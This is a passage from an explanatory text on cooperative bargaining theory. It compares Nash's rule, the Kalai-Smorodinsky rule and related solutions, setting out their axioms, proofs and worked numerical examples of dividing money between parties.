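The answer changes if the numbers are dollar values and both people have enough cash to pay each other. Each object should then go to whoever values it more, which yields a total gain of 18 dollars that payments can divide in any way. The product of the two gains is largest when each person gains 9 dollars, at 9 × 9 = 81. Helmedag reaches this split by pricing each object halfway between its two values. Bill pays 5.50 dollars for the pen, 2.50 for the toy and 4 for the knife, and Jack pays 3 for the book, so Bill pays Jack 9 dollars on balance.

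### Lists of options and many parties

With more than two parties, the rule maximizes the product of all their gains. Treutlein notes that there is still a single best point if the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, and all the parties can gain at once. In practice it's easier to maximize the sum of the logarithms of the gains. This picks the same point, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and larger numbers have larger logarithms. The sum avoids the enormous or tiny numbers that come from multiplying a hundred gains, and it has no local maximum below the best point where a computer search could get stuck.

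If Carol, who values money at face value, joins Ann and Bob in dividing the 100 dollars, the sum to maximize is

½ ln(Ann's dollars) + ln(Bob's dollars) + ln(Carol's dollars),

apart from a constant. The shares are proportional to the numbers in front of the logarithms, so Ann gets 20 dollars and the others get 40 each.

When the parties have a short list of options, the unknowns are the probabilities in a lottery over the list. If option k gives party i a gain of gᵢₖ and has probability pₖ, the task is to choose probabilities that maximize

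Σᵢ ln(Σₖ pₖ gᵢₖ).

Options that leave someone below the fallback stay on the list, since a lottery can include them and still benefit everyone on average. Ordinary optimization software finds the Nash point quickly, and a simple test confirms the answer. At the Nash point, the percentage changes in the parties' gains from switching to any option on the list add up to zero or less. Lotteries don't need to be checked separately because each one is an average of options.

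Of the four offices Ann and Bob had to choose from, the station office, at (70, 60), is the Nash point when the fallback is (0, 0). If Bob would instead work from home when they disagree, an option he scores at 20, their gains at the station are 70 and 40. Switching to the suburb would cut Ann's gain by 86 percent and double Bob's, so the station fails the test. The best lottery has an 11/12 chance of the station and a 1/12 chance of the suburb, with gains of 65 and 43.33. The product of these gains is 2,817, less than 1 percent above the 2,800 for the station alone, so few people would bother with the lottery.

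In a large group, it can be unclear who counts as a party. Treutlein considers three parties, two of whom want the same thing. Suppose Ann and Dan both care only about how much money goes to a certain charity, and Bob wants money for himself. Ann is risk-neutral in this example. If they divide 90 dollars, the Nash rule maximizes g × g × (90 − g), where g is the charity's share, and the charity gets 60 dollars. If Ann and Dan negotiated as one party, it would get 45. Treutlein thinks counting both is fair, since two people's aims are at stake. But counting both also gives an organization a reason to have its members negotiate as separate parties.

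### Stability when some parties leave

Nash proved his theorem for two parties, and independence is its most disputed axiom. Lensberg's *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare* (1985) replaced independence with multilateral stability, a condition that applies to groups of different sizes. If some parties take their agreed utilities and leave, and the remaining parties bargain again over what is left using the same rule, they must reach the same division as before.

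His example is a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who let an arbitrator divide the payment for building a house. The bricklayer finishes, is paid and leaves. If the carpenter then demands a larger share, the painter would be surprised to see the arbitrator agree, and a stable rule guarantees that the arbitrator will not.

Nash's rule passes this test. In the three-way split, Carol leaves with 40 dollars, and Ann and Bob divide the remaining 60. Nash's rule gives Ann a third of that, the same 20 dollars she already had. This is because, once Carol's gain is fixed, the split that maximizes the product of all three gains also maximizes the product of the other two. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give Ann about 17 dollars at first and about 22 dollars of what remained after Carol left, so she would want to reopen the deal.

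Lensberg proved that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, scale invariance, multilateral stability and anonymity, a stronger form of symmetry under which the parties' names don't matter. The theorem needs to assume efficiency only for problems with a single party. John Harsanyi showed in 1959 that if every pair settles by Nash's rule and no pair wants to renegotiate, the whole group must also be at the Nash point. Lensberg's theorem doesn't assume that pairs use Nash's rule.

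The theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible parties because its proof adds more and more imaginary parties to a problem. If the number of possible parties is fixed, other rules also satisfy the axioms. When there are at least three possible parties, also requiring the rule to be continuous, meaning that similar problems have similar answers, excludes the others.

Lensberg (1987), in *Stability and Collective Rationality*, proved that any efficient, continuous rule that is stable for pairs maximizes a sum of separate functions, one for each party's utility. Scale invariance then requires each function to be a logarithm, possibly with a different multiplier for each party, and symmetry makes the multipliers equal.

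Treutlein finds the stability condition very appealing, and the condition avoids the usual complaint about independence, since no one loses options that might have strengthened their position before the first agreement. But it assumes the fallback stays the same after someone leaves. Once the walls are up, a carpenter who walks away may do far more damage to the painter than he could have at the start. An arbitrator who expects to settle such disputes as they arise should check the fallback at each stage.

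### Weaker versions of independence

Several recent papers keep independence but apply it to fewer problems. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) requires it only between problems in which all parties have equally high best cases. If removing options reduces one party's best case, the agreement may then move against that party. Combined with continuity and versions of the other axioms, this weaker axiom permits a family of rules that includes both Nash's and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

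Nakamura describes these solutions in terms of an arbitrator who consults experts. Each expert measures every party's utility as a fraction of its best case, raises the fractions to exponents that add up to 1, and multiplies them. An expert who is unsure about the exponents reports the lowest plausible result. The arbitrator uses the highest report. With one expert who considers only equal exponents, this is Nash's rule. If that expert considers all exponents equally plausible, the lowest result puts all the weight on the worse-off party, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. For Ann and Bob, an expert who allows exponents between 0.48 and 0.52 gives Ann $35.14. With a range of 0.44 to 0.56 or wider, she gets the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of $38.20.

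Peitler weakens independence in a different way, and his rule moves the split in the opposite direction. He adds a condition that the options that were best without lotteries must stay best once lotteries are allowed, which Nash's rule violates. Together with his other axioms, this leads to a rule that sets each party's fallback to 0 and best case to 1, then maximizes the sum. Ann's and Bob's best cases are both 100, so the rule picks the largest-sum point, where Ann gets 25 dollars. Unlike the ordinary largest-sum rule, it gives the same answer if Ann changes her units.

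Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, allow a rule to return several acceptable answers. Independence then has two parts. First, an option chosen from a large set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Second, if any option chosen from the smaller set is also chosen from the larger one, then every option chosen from the smaller set must be. Most critics attack the first part, but Nakada and Nakamura object to the second. Suppose an arbitrator cannot decide between an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total, and accepts both. If a new outcome is then added that is better for everyone than the equal one, the arbitrator might reasonably drop the equal outcome and keep the unequal one, but the second part forbids this.

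They weaken the second part and find that the resulting rules still compare outcomes by the logarithms of the gains, but reject an outcome only if another is clearly better. One such rule uses a range of exponents and rejects an outcome only if another has a larger product for every exponent in the range. If Ann's exponent can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the rule accepts every efficient split that gives her between 25 and 42.86 dollars. Any such rule that treats the parties alike accepts the Nash point. An arbitrator can use the range to show how much the recommendation depends on assuming that the parties are equally strong.

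## Finding the Kalai-Smorodinsky point

Nash's rule can make a party worse off when its options improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky showed this with two small problems. In both, the fallback is (0, 0) and Ann's utility is listed first. The first feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). It is symmetric, so Nash's rule gives each party 0.75.

The second set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1), so its frontier is the straight line y = 1 − 0.3x. It contains the first set. If Ann has 0.75, Bob can now have 0.775 instead of 0.75, and if Ann has 1, he can have 0.7 instead of nothing. But the product x(1 − 0.3x) rises until x = 1, so Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7). Ann gets her maximum, and Bob drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

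Deng (2014), in *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods*, shows how such a change can happen when someone finds a way to split a good. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a boat, worth 0.75 to her and 0.25 to him, and a workshop, worth 0.25 to her and 0.75 to him. Ann gets the boat and Bob gets the workshop. They then realise they can separate the tools, worth 0.6 to Bob and nothing to Ann, from the building, worth 0.25 to Ann and 0.15 to Bob. If Ann takes the boat and the building, the gains are 1 and 0.6, and their product rises from 0.5625 to 0.6, so Nash's rule moves the building from Bob to Ann.

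A defender of Nash's rule can answer that Bob's earlier share depended on how much he had to give up for Ann to get more. Before the split, he would have lost all of his 0.75 by raising her from 0.75 to 1. Now he would lose 0.15. But Bob can fairly complain that he did better before anyone noticed the tools.

### The rule and its fourth axiom

If (a, b) is the fallback and (A, B) is the ideal point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky point is the point on the frontier where

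(x − a)/(A − a) = (y − b)/(B − b).

On a graph, the Kalai-Smorodinsky point is the farthest feasible point on the straight line from the fallback to the ideal point. In the second problem, the ideal point is (1, 1), so x = y = 1/1.3 = 0.769. Both parties get more than the 0.75 they had in the first problem. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, credits the rule to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky supplied the axioms in 1975.

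Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other axioms but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that Bob not end up with less if Ann's best case stays the same and he can now have at least as much as before at every level of her utility. Nash's rule violates it in the example, where Ann's best case is 1 in both problems but Bob gets less in the larger one.

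The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies this condition. If Bob's best case also stays the same, the line from the fallback does not move and the frontier crosses it at the same place or farther out, so neither party loses. If Bob's best case rises, the line also tilts in his favour.

The rule does not always reward an improvement. In the workshop example, it leaves the boat with Ann and the workshop with Bob until the tools are worth more than two thirds to him, so separating the tools may help no one. Deng considers this a flaw and proposes a different point, where the area of feasible points that are better for Ann equals the area of those that are better for Bob. When they divide 100 dollars, this gives Ann 35.53 dollars, between her Nash share and her Kalai-Smorodinsky share. Deng conjectures that only this rule guarantees that someone benefits from every such split.

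Both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule guarantee each of two parties at least half of its largest possible gain, as Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. The parties could each get half on average by tossing a coin to decide who gets their best case.

### Why only this rule satisfies the axioms

The proof for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule starts from a smaller symmetric problem inside the original and adds options, whereas Nash's proof starts from a larger symmetric problem that contains the original and removes options.

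By scale invariance, we can rescale any problem so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky point then has equal coordinates (k, k). For Ann and Bob's 100 dollars, we divide both utilities by 100 and get k = 0.618.

The smaller problem with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, and (k, k) is its only efficient point with equal utilities. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and efficiency must therefore pick (k, k).

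The smaller problem lies inside the original one, because the original is convex and contains all four corners. Both problems have the same ideal point, so individual monotonicity, applied to Ann and then to Bob, implies that neither can get less than k in the original problem. Since (k, k) is on the original frontier, neither can get more than k unless the other gets less. So the rule must pick (k, k), and changing the scales back gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky point.

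The argument assumes that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible, but Ann's best deal might unavoidably give Bob something too. Demuynck therefore first adds every point that the parties could reach by throwing utility away. This changes neither the ideal point nor the frontier. By monotonicity, neither party loses from the addition, and since the old agreement was already efficient, neither can gain without hurting the other, so the agreement stays the same.

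Roth points out that the proof needs only a weaker axiom, which applies when options are added but both parties' best cases stay the same. So someone who doubts that Bob should always benefit when his own best case rises can still accept the theorem.

### Disputes over small items

Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) offer a different argument for the rule in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*. They imagine a divorcing couple who agree to divide their property by a bargaining rule but go to court over who owns one vase. The court is equally likely to favour either side, and its decision moves the fallback slightly in a random direction before the couple apply the rule.

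In one example, Ann's utility x can be at most 1, Bob's can be at most 1 − x/2, and the fallback is (0.2, 0.1). Nash's rule gives (1, 0.5), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives (0.733, 0.633). If a court case shifts the fallback by 0.01, Bob's utility rises by about 0.0017 on average under Nash's rule and by about 0.000006 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Bob therefore has a much stronger reason to keep going to court under Nash's rule.

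The example favours their argument because the Nash point is exactly where Ann's utility reaches its limit. A ruling for her therefore changes nothing, while a ruling for Bob moves the agreement his way. They also work out the division that would leave both parties indifferent to going to court. This division is not always efficient, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point appears always to be at least as good as it for both parties, which is not true of the Nash point.

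### Computing the point

For Ann and Bob's 100 dollars, the line from the fallback to the ideal point is y = x. It crosses the frontier where

x = 100 − x²/100,

which gives x = −50 + √12,500 = 61.80, or 38.20 dollars for Ann. Each gets 61.8 percent of their best case.

If there is no convenient formula for the frontier, we can find the crossing by bisection. Chen and Hooker describe the rule as going the largest feasible fraction t of the way from the fallback to the ideal point. We start with t between 0 and 1. At each step we test the middle of the range and keep the upper half if that point is feasible, or the lower half if it isn't. For Ann and Bob, a point is feasible if it takes no more than 100 dollars.

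| Fraction t | Ann needs | Bob needs | Total | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.00 | 50.00 | 75.00 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 56.25 | 75.00 | 131.25 | No |
| 0.625 | 39.06 | 62.50 | 101.56 | No |
| 0.5625 | 31.64 | 56.25 | 87.89 | Yes |
| 0.59375 | 35.25 | 59.38 | 94.63 | Yes |

After five tests, t is between 0.594 and 0.625. After ten, the range is only 0.001 wide.

A change in the fallback also changes the ideal point, so we have to recalculate both. If Bob has an income of 40 dollars while they talk, Ann's highest possible utility is 77.46 and Bob's largest possible gain is 60. Each still gets 61.8 percent of their largest possible gain, so Ann gets 22.92 dollars, compared with 20 under Nash's rule. If Bob has no such income but Ann is more cautious, with a utility proportional to the fourth root of her money, she gets 27.55 of the 100 dollars, compared with 20 under Nash's rule.

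With a list of options and lotteries over them, the calculation is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly. Let Gᵢ be party i's largest possible gain, gᵢₖ its gain from option k, and pₖ the probability of option k. The task is to choose the probabilities that make t as large as possible while

Σₖ pₖ gᵢₖ ≥ t Gᵢ for every party i.

For the four offices, with a fallback of (0, 0), the Kalai-Smorodinsky point is a 90 percent chance of the station and a 10 percent chance of the suburb, which gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 64 each. Nash's rule picks the station, which gives Ann 70 and Bob 60. If Bob's fallback is 20 instead, the chance of the suburb at the Kalai-Smorodinsky point rises to 21.5 percent, and the expected utilities are 57.1 for Ann and 68.6 for Bob.

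In this second case, Ann's best case is 94, because Bob would refuse the harbour. Kıbrıs mentions a variant of the rule that ignores such refusals when setting best cases, which would raise hers to 100 and give her 59.1. An arbitrator should settle which version applies before anyone calculates an answer.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also gives a lottery in Bill and Jack's barter. Bill's largest possible gain is 18, when he has everything except the hat and the book. Jack's is 8.5, from a coin toss between one division that leaves Bill 2 worse off than before and another that leaves him 2 better off. Under the rule, Bill gets the pen, the toy and the box for certain and the knife with 86 percent probability. He gains 11.17 and Jack gains 5.28, each about 62 percent of the largest possible gain. Nash's rule gives Bill the knife for certain.

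### Three or more parties

Nash's rule extends easily to any number of parties, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not. Suppose Carol needs one partner for a project, and both Ann and Bob want the job. Carol and the chosen partner each gain 1, and the other person gains nothing. If we list utilities in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, the feasible set has corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so the rule requires all three to have the same utility. But Carol's utility is the sum of Ann's and Bob's under any lottery, so the three can be equal only at 0. The line from the fallback to the ideal point therefore meets the feasible set only at the fallback, and under the rule they abandon the project. Under Nash's rule, they toss a coin for the job, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1).

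If Carol could throw away part of her gain, the rule would give each of them 0.5, which is better but still wasteful. In *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) describe a similar case in which the rule gives all three parties 0.5, although the third could have 1 without the others getting less.

Equal fractions make sense between Ann and Bob, who are competing for the same job. Carol is not competing with either of them, so holding her to their level helps no one. This problem cannot arise with two parties, because the line to the ideal point always crosses the part of the frontier where one party's gain is the other's loss. It also cannot arise in a larger group if utility can be thrown away and each party can always give up a little of its gain in a way that benefits all the others. Dividing money meets both conditions, so the rule works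 when Ann, Bob and Carol split 100 dollars.

### Roth's impossibility result

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together. This holds even for the weak version of monotonicity, which applies only when options are added and everyone's best case stays the same.

The proof compares two problems. In the first, the choice of Carol's partner, every efficient agreement gives Carol 1, so an efficient rule must give her 1. In the second, each of the three can have any utility from 0 to 1 as long as the total is at most 2. This problem is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each of them 2/3.

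The second problem contains every option in the first, since (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both add up to 2. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both. Monotonicity therefore requires Carol to get at least 1 in the second problem, but she gets 2/3. The same argument works for more than three parties. It does not use scale invariance, so allowing comparisons between the parties' utilities would not remove the conflict.

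### Raising the remaining parties in turn

*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) keeps efficiency and weakens monotonicity. Imai's rule first raises every party's fraction of its largest possible gain at the same rate. When some parties cannot go higher without pushing someone else below the level reached so far, their fractions stay fixed and the others continue to rise until no one can rise further. In the partner example, Ann and Bob stop at 0.5 and Carol continues to 1.

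Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing their 100 dollars, and in the same negotiation Carol and Dan both want the only parking space. The best Carol and Dan can do is toss a coin, which gives each of them half of their best case. The original rule would then hold Ann and Bob to half as well, so Ann would get 25 dollars, Bob would get 50, and the other 25 would be wasted. Imai's rule leaves Carol and Dan at half but lets Ann and Bob each reach 61.8 percent of their best case, as they would have if they had bargained by themselves.

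To compute the agreement, we first solve the linear programme for the largest fraction t that every party can have. Then, for each party, we find the highest fraction it could reach if all the others kept at least t. We fix the parties that cannot exceed t at that fraction. There is always at least one, because if every party could exceed t separately, an equal lottery over those deals would raise them all above t. We then repeat the procedure for the remaining parties.

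Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, states the result as a ranking. Of two agreements, the one whose lowest fraction is larger ranks higher. If their lowest fractions are equal, the next-lowest fractions decide, and so on. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses this ranking in machine learning, where the parties are groups of people affected by one predictive model and the aim is to improve the outcome for the group that has gained least relative to what was possible for it.

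Imai's version of monotonicity protects a party only if the options of the other parties among themselves stay the same. In Roth's second problem, Ann and Bob can both have 1 if Carol has 0, which was impossible in the first. Their options have improved as well, so the axiom allows Carol to drop from 1 to 2/3. She may still wonder why she should lose anything when no option has disappeared.

The rule can also impose a large loss on one person for tiny gains to others. Suppose that Ann and Bob could also do the project without Carol, and that each would then gain 0.51. Under Imai's rule, they now do this about half the time, and otherwise a coin toss decides Carol's partner, so that all three get 0.505. Carol's gain falls by almost half so that Ann's and Bob's can each rise by 0.005. Nash's rule still gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). Chen and Hooker want a fair rule to give priority to those in greatest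 need, but with a limit on how much others lose, and here Carol loses about 50 times what Ann and Bob gain together.

Under both versions of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, counting two parties who share a goal as one party or as two makes no difference, because their fractions are always equal.

### When lotteries are not available

Feasible sets are not always convex. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, give the example of two competing firms with unequal costs that are not allowed to pay each other. If the parties also cannot use lotteries, Nash's rule may give several answers, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still gives exactly one as long as the parties can discard utility.

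The single point chosen by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can be poor. Suppose Ann and Bob have only two deals, worth (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). They can throw utility away but cannot toss a coin to choose between the deals. Nash's rule allows either deal, since both have a product of 0.4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects (0.4, 0.4), the farthest feasible point on the line from (0, 0) to the ideal point (1, 1). Either deal would give one person 0.6 more without leaving the other worse off.

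The rule still satisfies a weaker form of efficiency, in that no other deal is better for both people. Conley and Wilkie (1991) proved in *The bargaining problem without convexity* that, with this weaker axiom, Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem also holds for non-convex problems.

If the parties cannot throw utility away either, their options are separate points, and the line will usually miss all of them. A natural substitute is to choose the option whose lowest fraction is highest, breaking ties by the next-lowest fraction, as in Imai's rule. *Nonconvex n-person bargaining* (2003) derives a family of efficient rules of this type from four axioms. For the four offices, with a fallback of (0, 0), the lowest fraction is 0.6 at the station, 0.4 at the park, and 0.1 at the harbour and the suburb. Ann and Bob would therefore move to the station, as they would under Nash's rule.

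## Choosing between the two by their axioms

The choice between Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on the fourth axiom, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives for Nash and individual monotonicity for Kalai-Smorodinsky. Two simpler rules, one that equalises the parties' gains and one that maximises the sum of their utilities, help to show how much these properties matter.

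### The equal-gains and largest-sum points

At the largest-sum point, one more unit of utility for Ann lowers Bob's by exactly one unit. On their frontier, Bob's utility falls at a rate of x/50, which reaches 1 at x = 50, so Ann gets 25 dollars. At the equal-gains point, x − a = y − b, where (a, b) is the fallback. With a fallback of (0, 0), this gives x = y = 61.80, so Ann gets 38.20 dollars. This is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, but only because both best cases are 100.

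The rules give different results if Bob has an income of 40 dollars while they talk. Ann then gets 17.80 dollars under equal gains, 20 under Nash's rule and 22.92 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The largest-sum rule still gives her 25 because it does not depend on the fallback, so it can select a deal that someone will refuse. If Bob's income were 80 dollars, he would turn down the 75 it gives him. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the choice to deals that leave nobody below the fallback avoids this. Bob would then get 80 dollars and Ann 20.

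Requiring equal gains can waste money. Suppose Ann has no use for more than 16 dollars, so her utility stops rising at 40. The rule also limits Bob's utility to 40, which leaves 44 dollars unallocated. An obvious fix is to let one party keep gaining when this doesn't reduce the other's gain.

### What each rule satisfies

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
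| Efficiency | Yes | Yes, for two parties | Only with the repair | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if ties go to the most equal point |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No rule can satisfy every axiom in the table. Nash proved that only his rule satisfies the first four, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 example shows that his rule violates the fifth.

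However, any four of the five axioms are compatible. Giving up independence leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and giving up scale invariance allows equal gains with the repair. Few people would give up efficiency or symmetry, so the choice is mainly which of scale invariance, independence and monotonicity to give up.

Equal gains has a stronger property than the table shows. Under this rule, nobody loses when options are added, even if the parties' best cases change. Kıbrıs gives a proof, based on a 1977 paper by Kalai, that no other rule combines this with symmetry, a weak form of efficiency and indifference to where each utility scale has its zero. The proof uses the square with one corner at the fallback and the opposite corner at the equal-gains point. By symmetry and weak efficiency, any such rule must pick the square's outer corner. The original problem contains the square, so neither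 party can get less in it than at that corner. On a frontier that slopes downward everywhere, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so the rule must pick the equal-gains point in the original problem too.

### Two tests

For the first test, suppose the 100 dollars come from a fund that may not pay Bob more than 70. The cap removes only splits that Nash's rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and equal gains would not have picked. For the second test, suppose there is no cap and Ann's utility is halved from 10√m to 5√m.

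| Rule | Ann's dollars at first | Bob capped at 70 | Ann's utilities halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.20 | 50.34 | 38.20 |
| Equal gains | 38.20 | 38.20 | 60.96 |
| Largest sum | 25.00 | 30.00 | 6.25 |

The cap lowers Bob's best case to 70, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now requires x/100 = y/70. Bob's share drops from 61.80 to 49.66 dollars because the fund ruled out payments that the rule would not have given him. The largest-sum point also moves, but independence allows this because the cap removed the original largest-sum split.

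Halving Ann's utilities has opposite effects on the other two rules. The equal-gains rule gives Ann more money to make up for her smaller numbers. The largest-sum rule gives her less, because a dollar now adds more to the total if it goes to Bob.

If Ann's numbers only represent her choices between gambles, both of these changes are mistakes. But the halving can also describe a real change. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers parties who may lose their shares after the deal. A 50 percent chance of losing hers halves Ann's expected utility from every split. Under scale invariance, her risk doesn't change Bob's share. Equal gains would reduce his share to compensate her for the risk, and the largest sum would give him most of her money because it is safer with him.

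Rachmilevitch also considers utilities that measure willingness to pay. Scale invariance then becomes the principle of justice that nobody should do worse because the other party wants the good more intensely. People can reasonably reject that principle. If two hospitals are dividing a vaccine and the utilities are lives saved, an arbitrator who ignored the units would ignore how many more lives a dose saves at one hospital than at the other, which is what matters most.

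### Should options that nobody chose matter?

The criticism of independence goes back to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, according to Kapeller and Steinerberger, who also report a suspicion that the axiom appeals mainly because it makes computation easy. They cite a remark by the economist William Thomson that the profession probably adopted Nash's rule for the same reason.

The critics mainly argue that extreme options give each side something to concede. Ann can offer to stop asking for 90 dollars if Bob stops asking for 90. Once the fund caps Bob at 70, he has less to give up. Nash's rule still gives him 66.67 dollars, which is 95 percent of his new best case, while Ann gets 58 percent of hers.

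A defender of Nash's rule can reply that the parties have thought hard about deals near the likely agreement but know little about what would happen if one of them took nearly everything. The Kalai-Smorodinsky point depends on these extreme cases. Capping Bob at 99 dollars instead of 100 gives Ann 34 cents more, and if she can persuade an arbitrator that no fund would pay Bob more than 70, she gains 12.14 dollars. Under Nash's rule, neither party has a reason to argue about such caps.

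Removing unchosen options doesn't change the answer Nash's rule gives, but adding an option can change it a great deal, as Bob found when the tools were separated from the workshop.

Models of negotiation also tend to favour Nash's rule. Kıbrıs describes a game, analysed by Eric van Damme in 1986, in which each party names a rule. If the two rules recommend different agreements, neither party may receive more than its own rule gave it, and both rules are applied again to the remaining deals. Suppose Ann names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Bob names Nash's. Ann's rule first gives her 38.20 dollars, then 35.62, then 34.44, and so on towards 33.33, while Bob's rule recommends the same agreement every round. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, both parties name Nash's rule in the only equilibrium. However, the game's design favours Nash's rule, because each round removes extreme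 options and this doesn't change what Nash's rule recommends.

Much of the disagreement is about what an agreement is. If an arbitrator ranks all outcomes by a fixed standard and picks the best, independence follows, because the best outcome in a large set is also the best in any subset that contains it. Nakamura points out that scale invariance is then the doubtful axiom, since a fixed standard need not adjust when someone's utilities double. If the agreement is instead a balance between competing claims, it can reasonably change when a claim is removed.

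The two rules disagree about independence only when removing options takes away somebody's best case. Both satisfy a weaker axiom, which Roth proposed in 1977, that applies independence only when the removal leaves the fallback and both best cases unchanged.

### Should better options ever hurt?

The practical argument for monotonicity is that it removes an incentive to hide useful information. Bob does better under Nash's rule if he keeps quiet about the tools, whereas under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule he never loses by mentioning them.

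That protection covers only improvements that leave the other party's best case unchanged. Suppose Bob is capped at 70 dollars and Ann discovers a legal way around the cap. If she mentions it, her share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule falls from 50.34 to 38.20 dollars, although no option has disappeared. Her share would not change under Nash's rule or equal gains.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not always reward an improvement more than Nash's rule does. In an example from Rachmilevitch, Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 1, and Ann can have up to 2 if Bob gives up one unit for each extra unit of hers. If this trade-off disappears, so that Ann can have 2 while Bob has 1, her utility rises by 1 under Nash's rule but by only 2/3 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

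A deeper difficulty is that the axiom compares utilities, which can rise when nothing has improved. Suppose Bob becomes as cautious as Ann, so that b dollars give him a utility of 10√b. His best case is still 100, but every amount between 0 and 100 dollars now has a higher utility, so his options on the graph improve at every level of Ann's utility between the two extremes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises his utility from 61.80 to 70.71, but his share falls from 61.80 dollars to 50. The graph can look the same whether a party has found new options or changed preferences, and the axiom is persuasive only in the first case.

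Treutlein rejects the idea of fairness behind the axiom, arguing that fairness between two parties means splitting the gains equally or in line with their power, and that an equal split makes sense only if they share a currency. Treutlein wants a rule that parties who can't communicate would each arrive at on their own, and prefers Nash's partly because it is simpler and better known. Google Scholar searches consistently returned more than ten times as many papers for Nash's.

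### What caution costs

Both rules give Ann less money the more risk-averse she is. Bob values money at face value throughout this table.

| Ann's utility is proportional to | Ann's dollars, Nash | Ann's dollars, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| m | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| the square root of m | 33.33 | 38.20 |
| the fourth root of m | 20.00 | 27.55 |
| the tenth root of m | 9.09 | 16.49 |

A very cautious person values a small sum almost as much as a large one. Ann therefore reaches any given fraction of her best case with less money, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule equalises those fractions. Nash's rule depends on the percentage by which an extra dollar raises her gain, which also falls as she becomes more cautious. Kıbrıs reports a general 1981 result by Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler that, under both rules, a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent.

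The result has exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a party when the deal might leave it worse off than no deal. Suppose a venture has an even chance of paying 100 dollars and otherwise pays nothing. Ann must put in 20 dollars, and Bob can't compensate her if it fails. If both are risk-neutral, both rules give Ann 70 of the 100 dollars when it succeeds. If Ann minds each dollar of loss twice as much as she values a dollar of gain, she gets 80, because Bob has to pay her more to take the risk.

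Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between caution and weak bargaining "highly fragile" under both rules. They compare a bargainer with one who is more risk-averse at almost every amount, but not all. In our example, suppose Ann becomes risk-neutral about her first dollar, while her attitude to gambles over larger amounts stays the same. Her share rises from 33.33 to 35.31 dollars under Nash's rule and from 38.20 to 39.29 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. She could then become slightly more cautious about every amount above one dollar and still get more than she did originally.

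Using only each party's ranking of the outcomes, and ignoring its attitude to gambles, does not avoid the issue. As Kıbrıs explains, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that for two parties, the only rules that depend on rankings alone are those that always favour the same party and the one that always leaves both at the fallback.

### Where the rules agree

Both rules pick the same point whenever changing the units makes the problem symmetric. For example, if the frontier is a straight line between the two best cases, both pick its midpoint. In these cases the three shared axioms already determine the answer, so the choice of the fourth doesn't change it.

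Side payments often make the frontier straight. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and 10 million dollars to Bob. If they can only divide the tokens, both rules give each of them 50, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets 500 million dollars. If Bob can also pay Alice, both rules give him all the tokens and have him pay her 500 million dollars.

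One reader objected that a fair split should partly reflect how much better Bob is at using the tokens. The author replied that both people must consent to the deal, which makes their positions symmetric. So people can still dispute an answer that both rules give, and allowing payments can matter far more than the choice of rule.

### What lies between them
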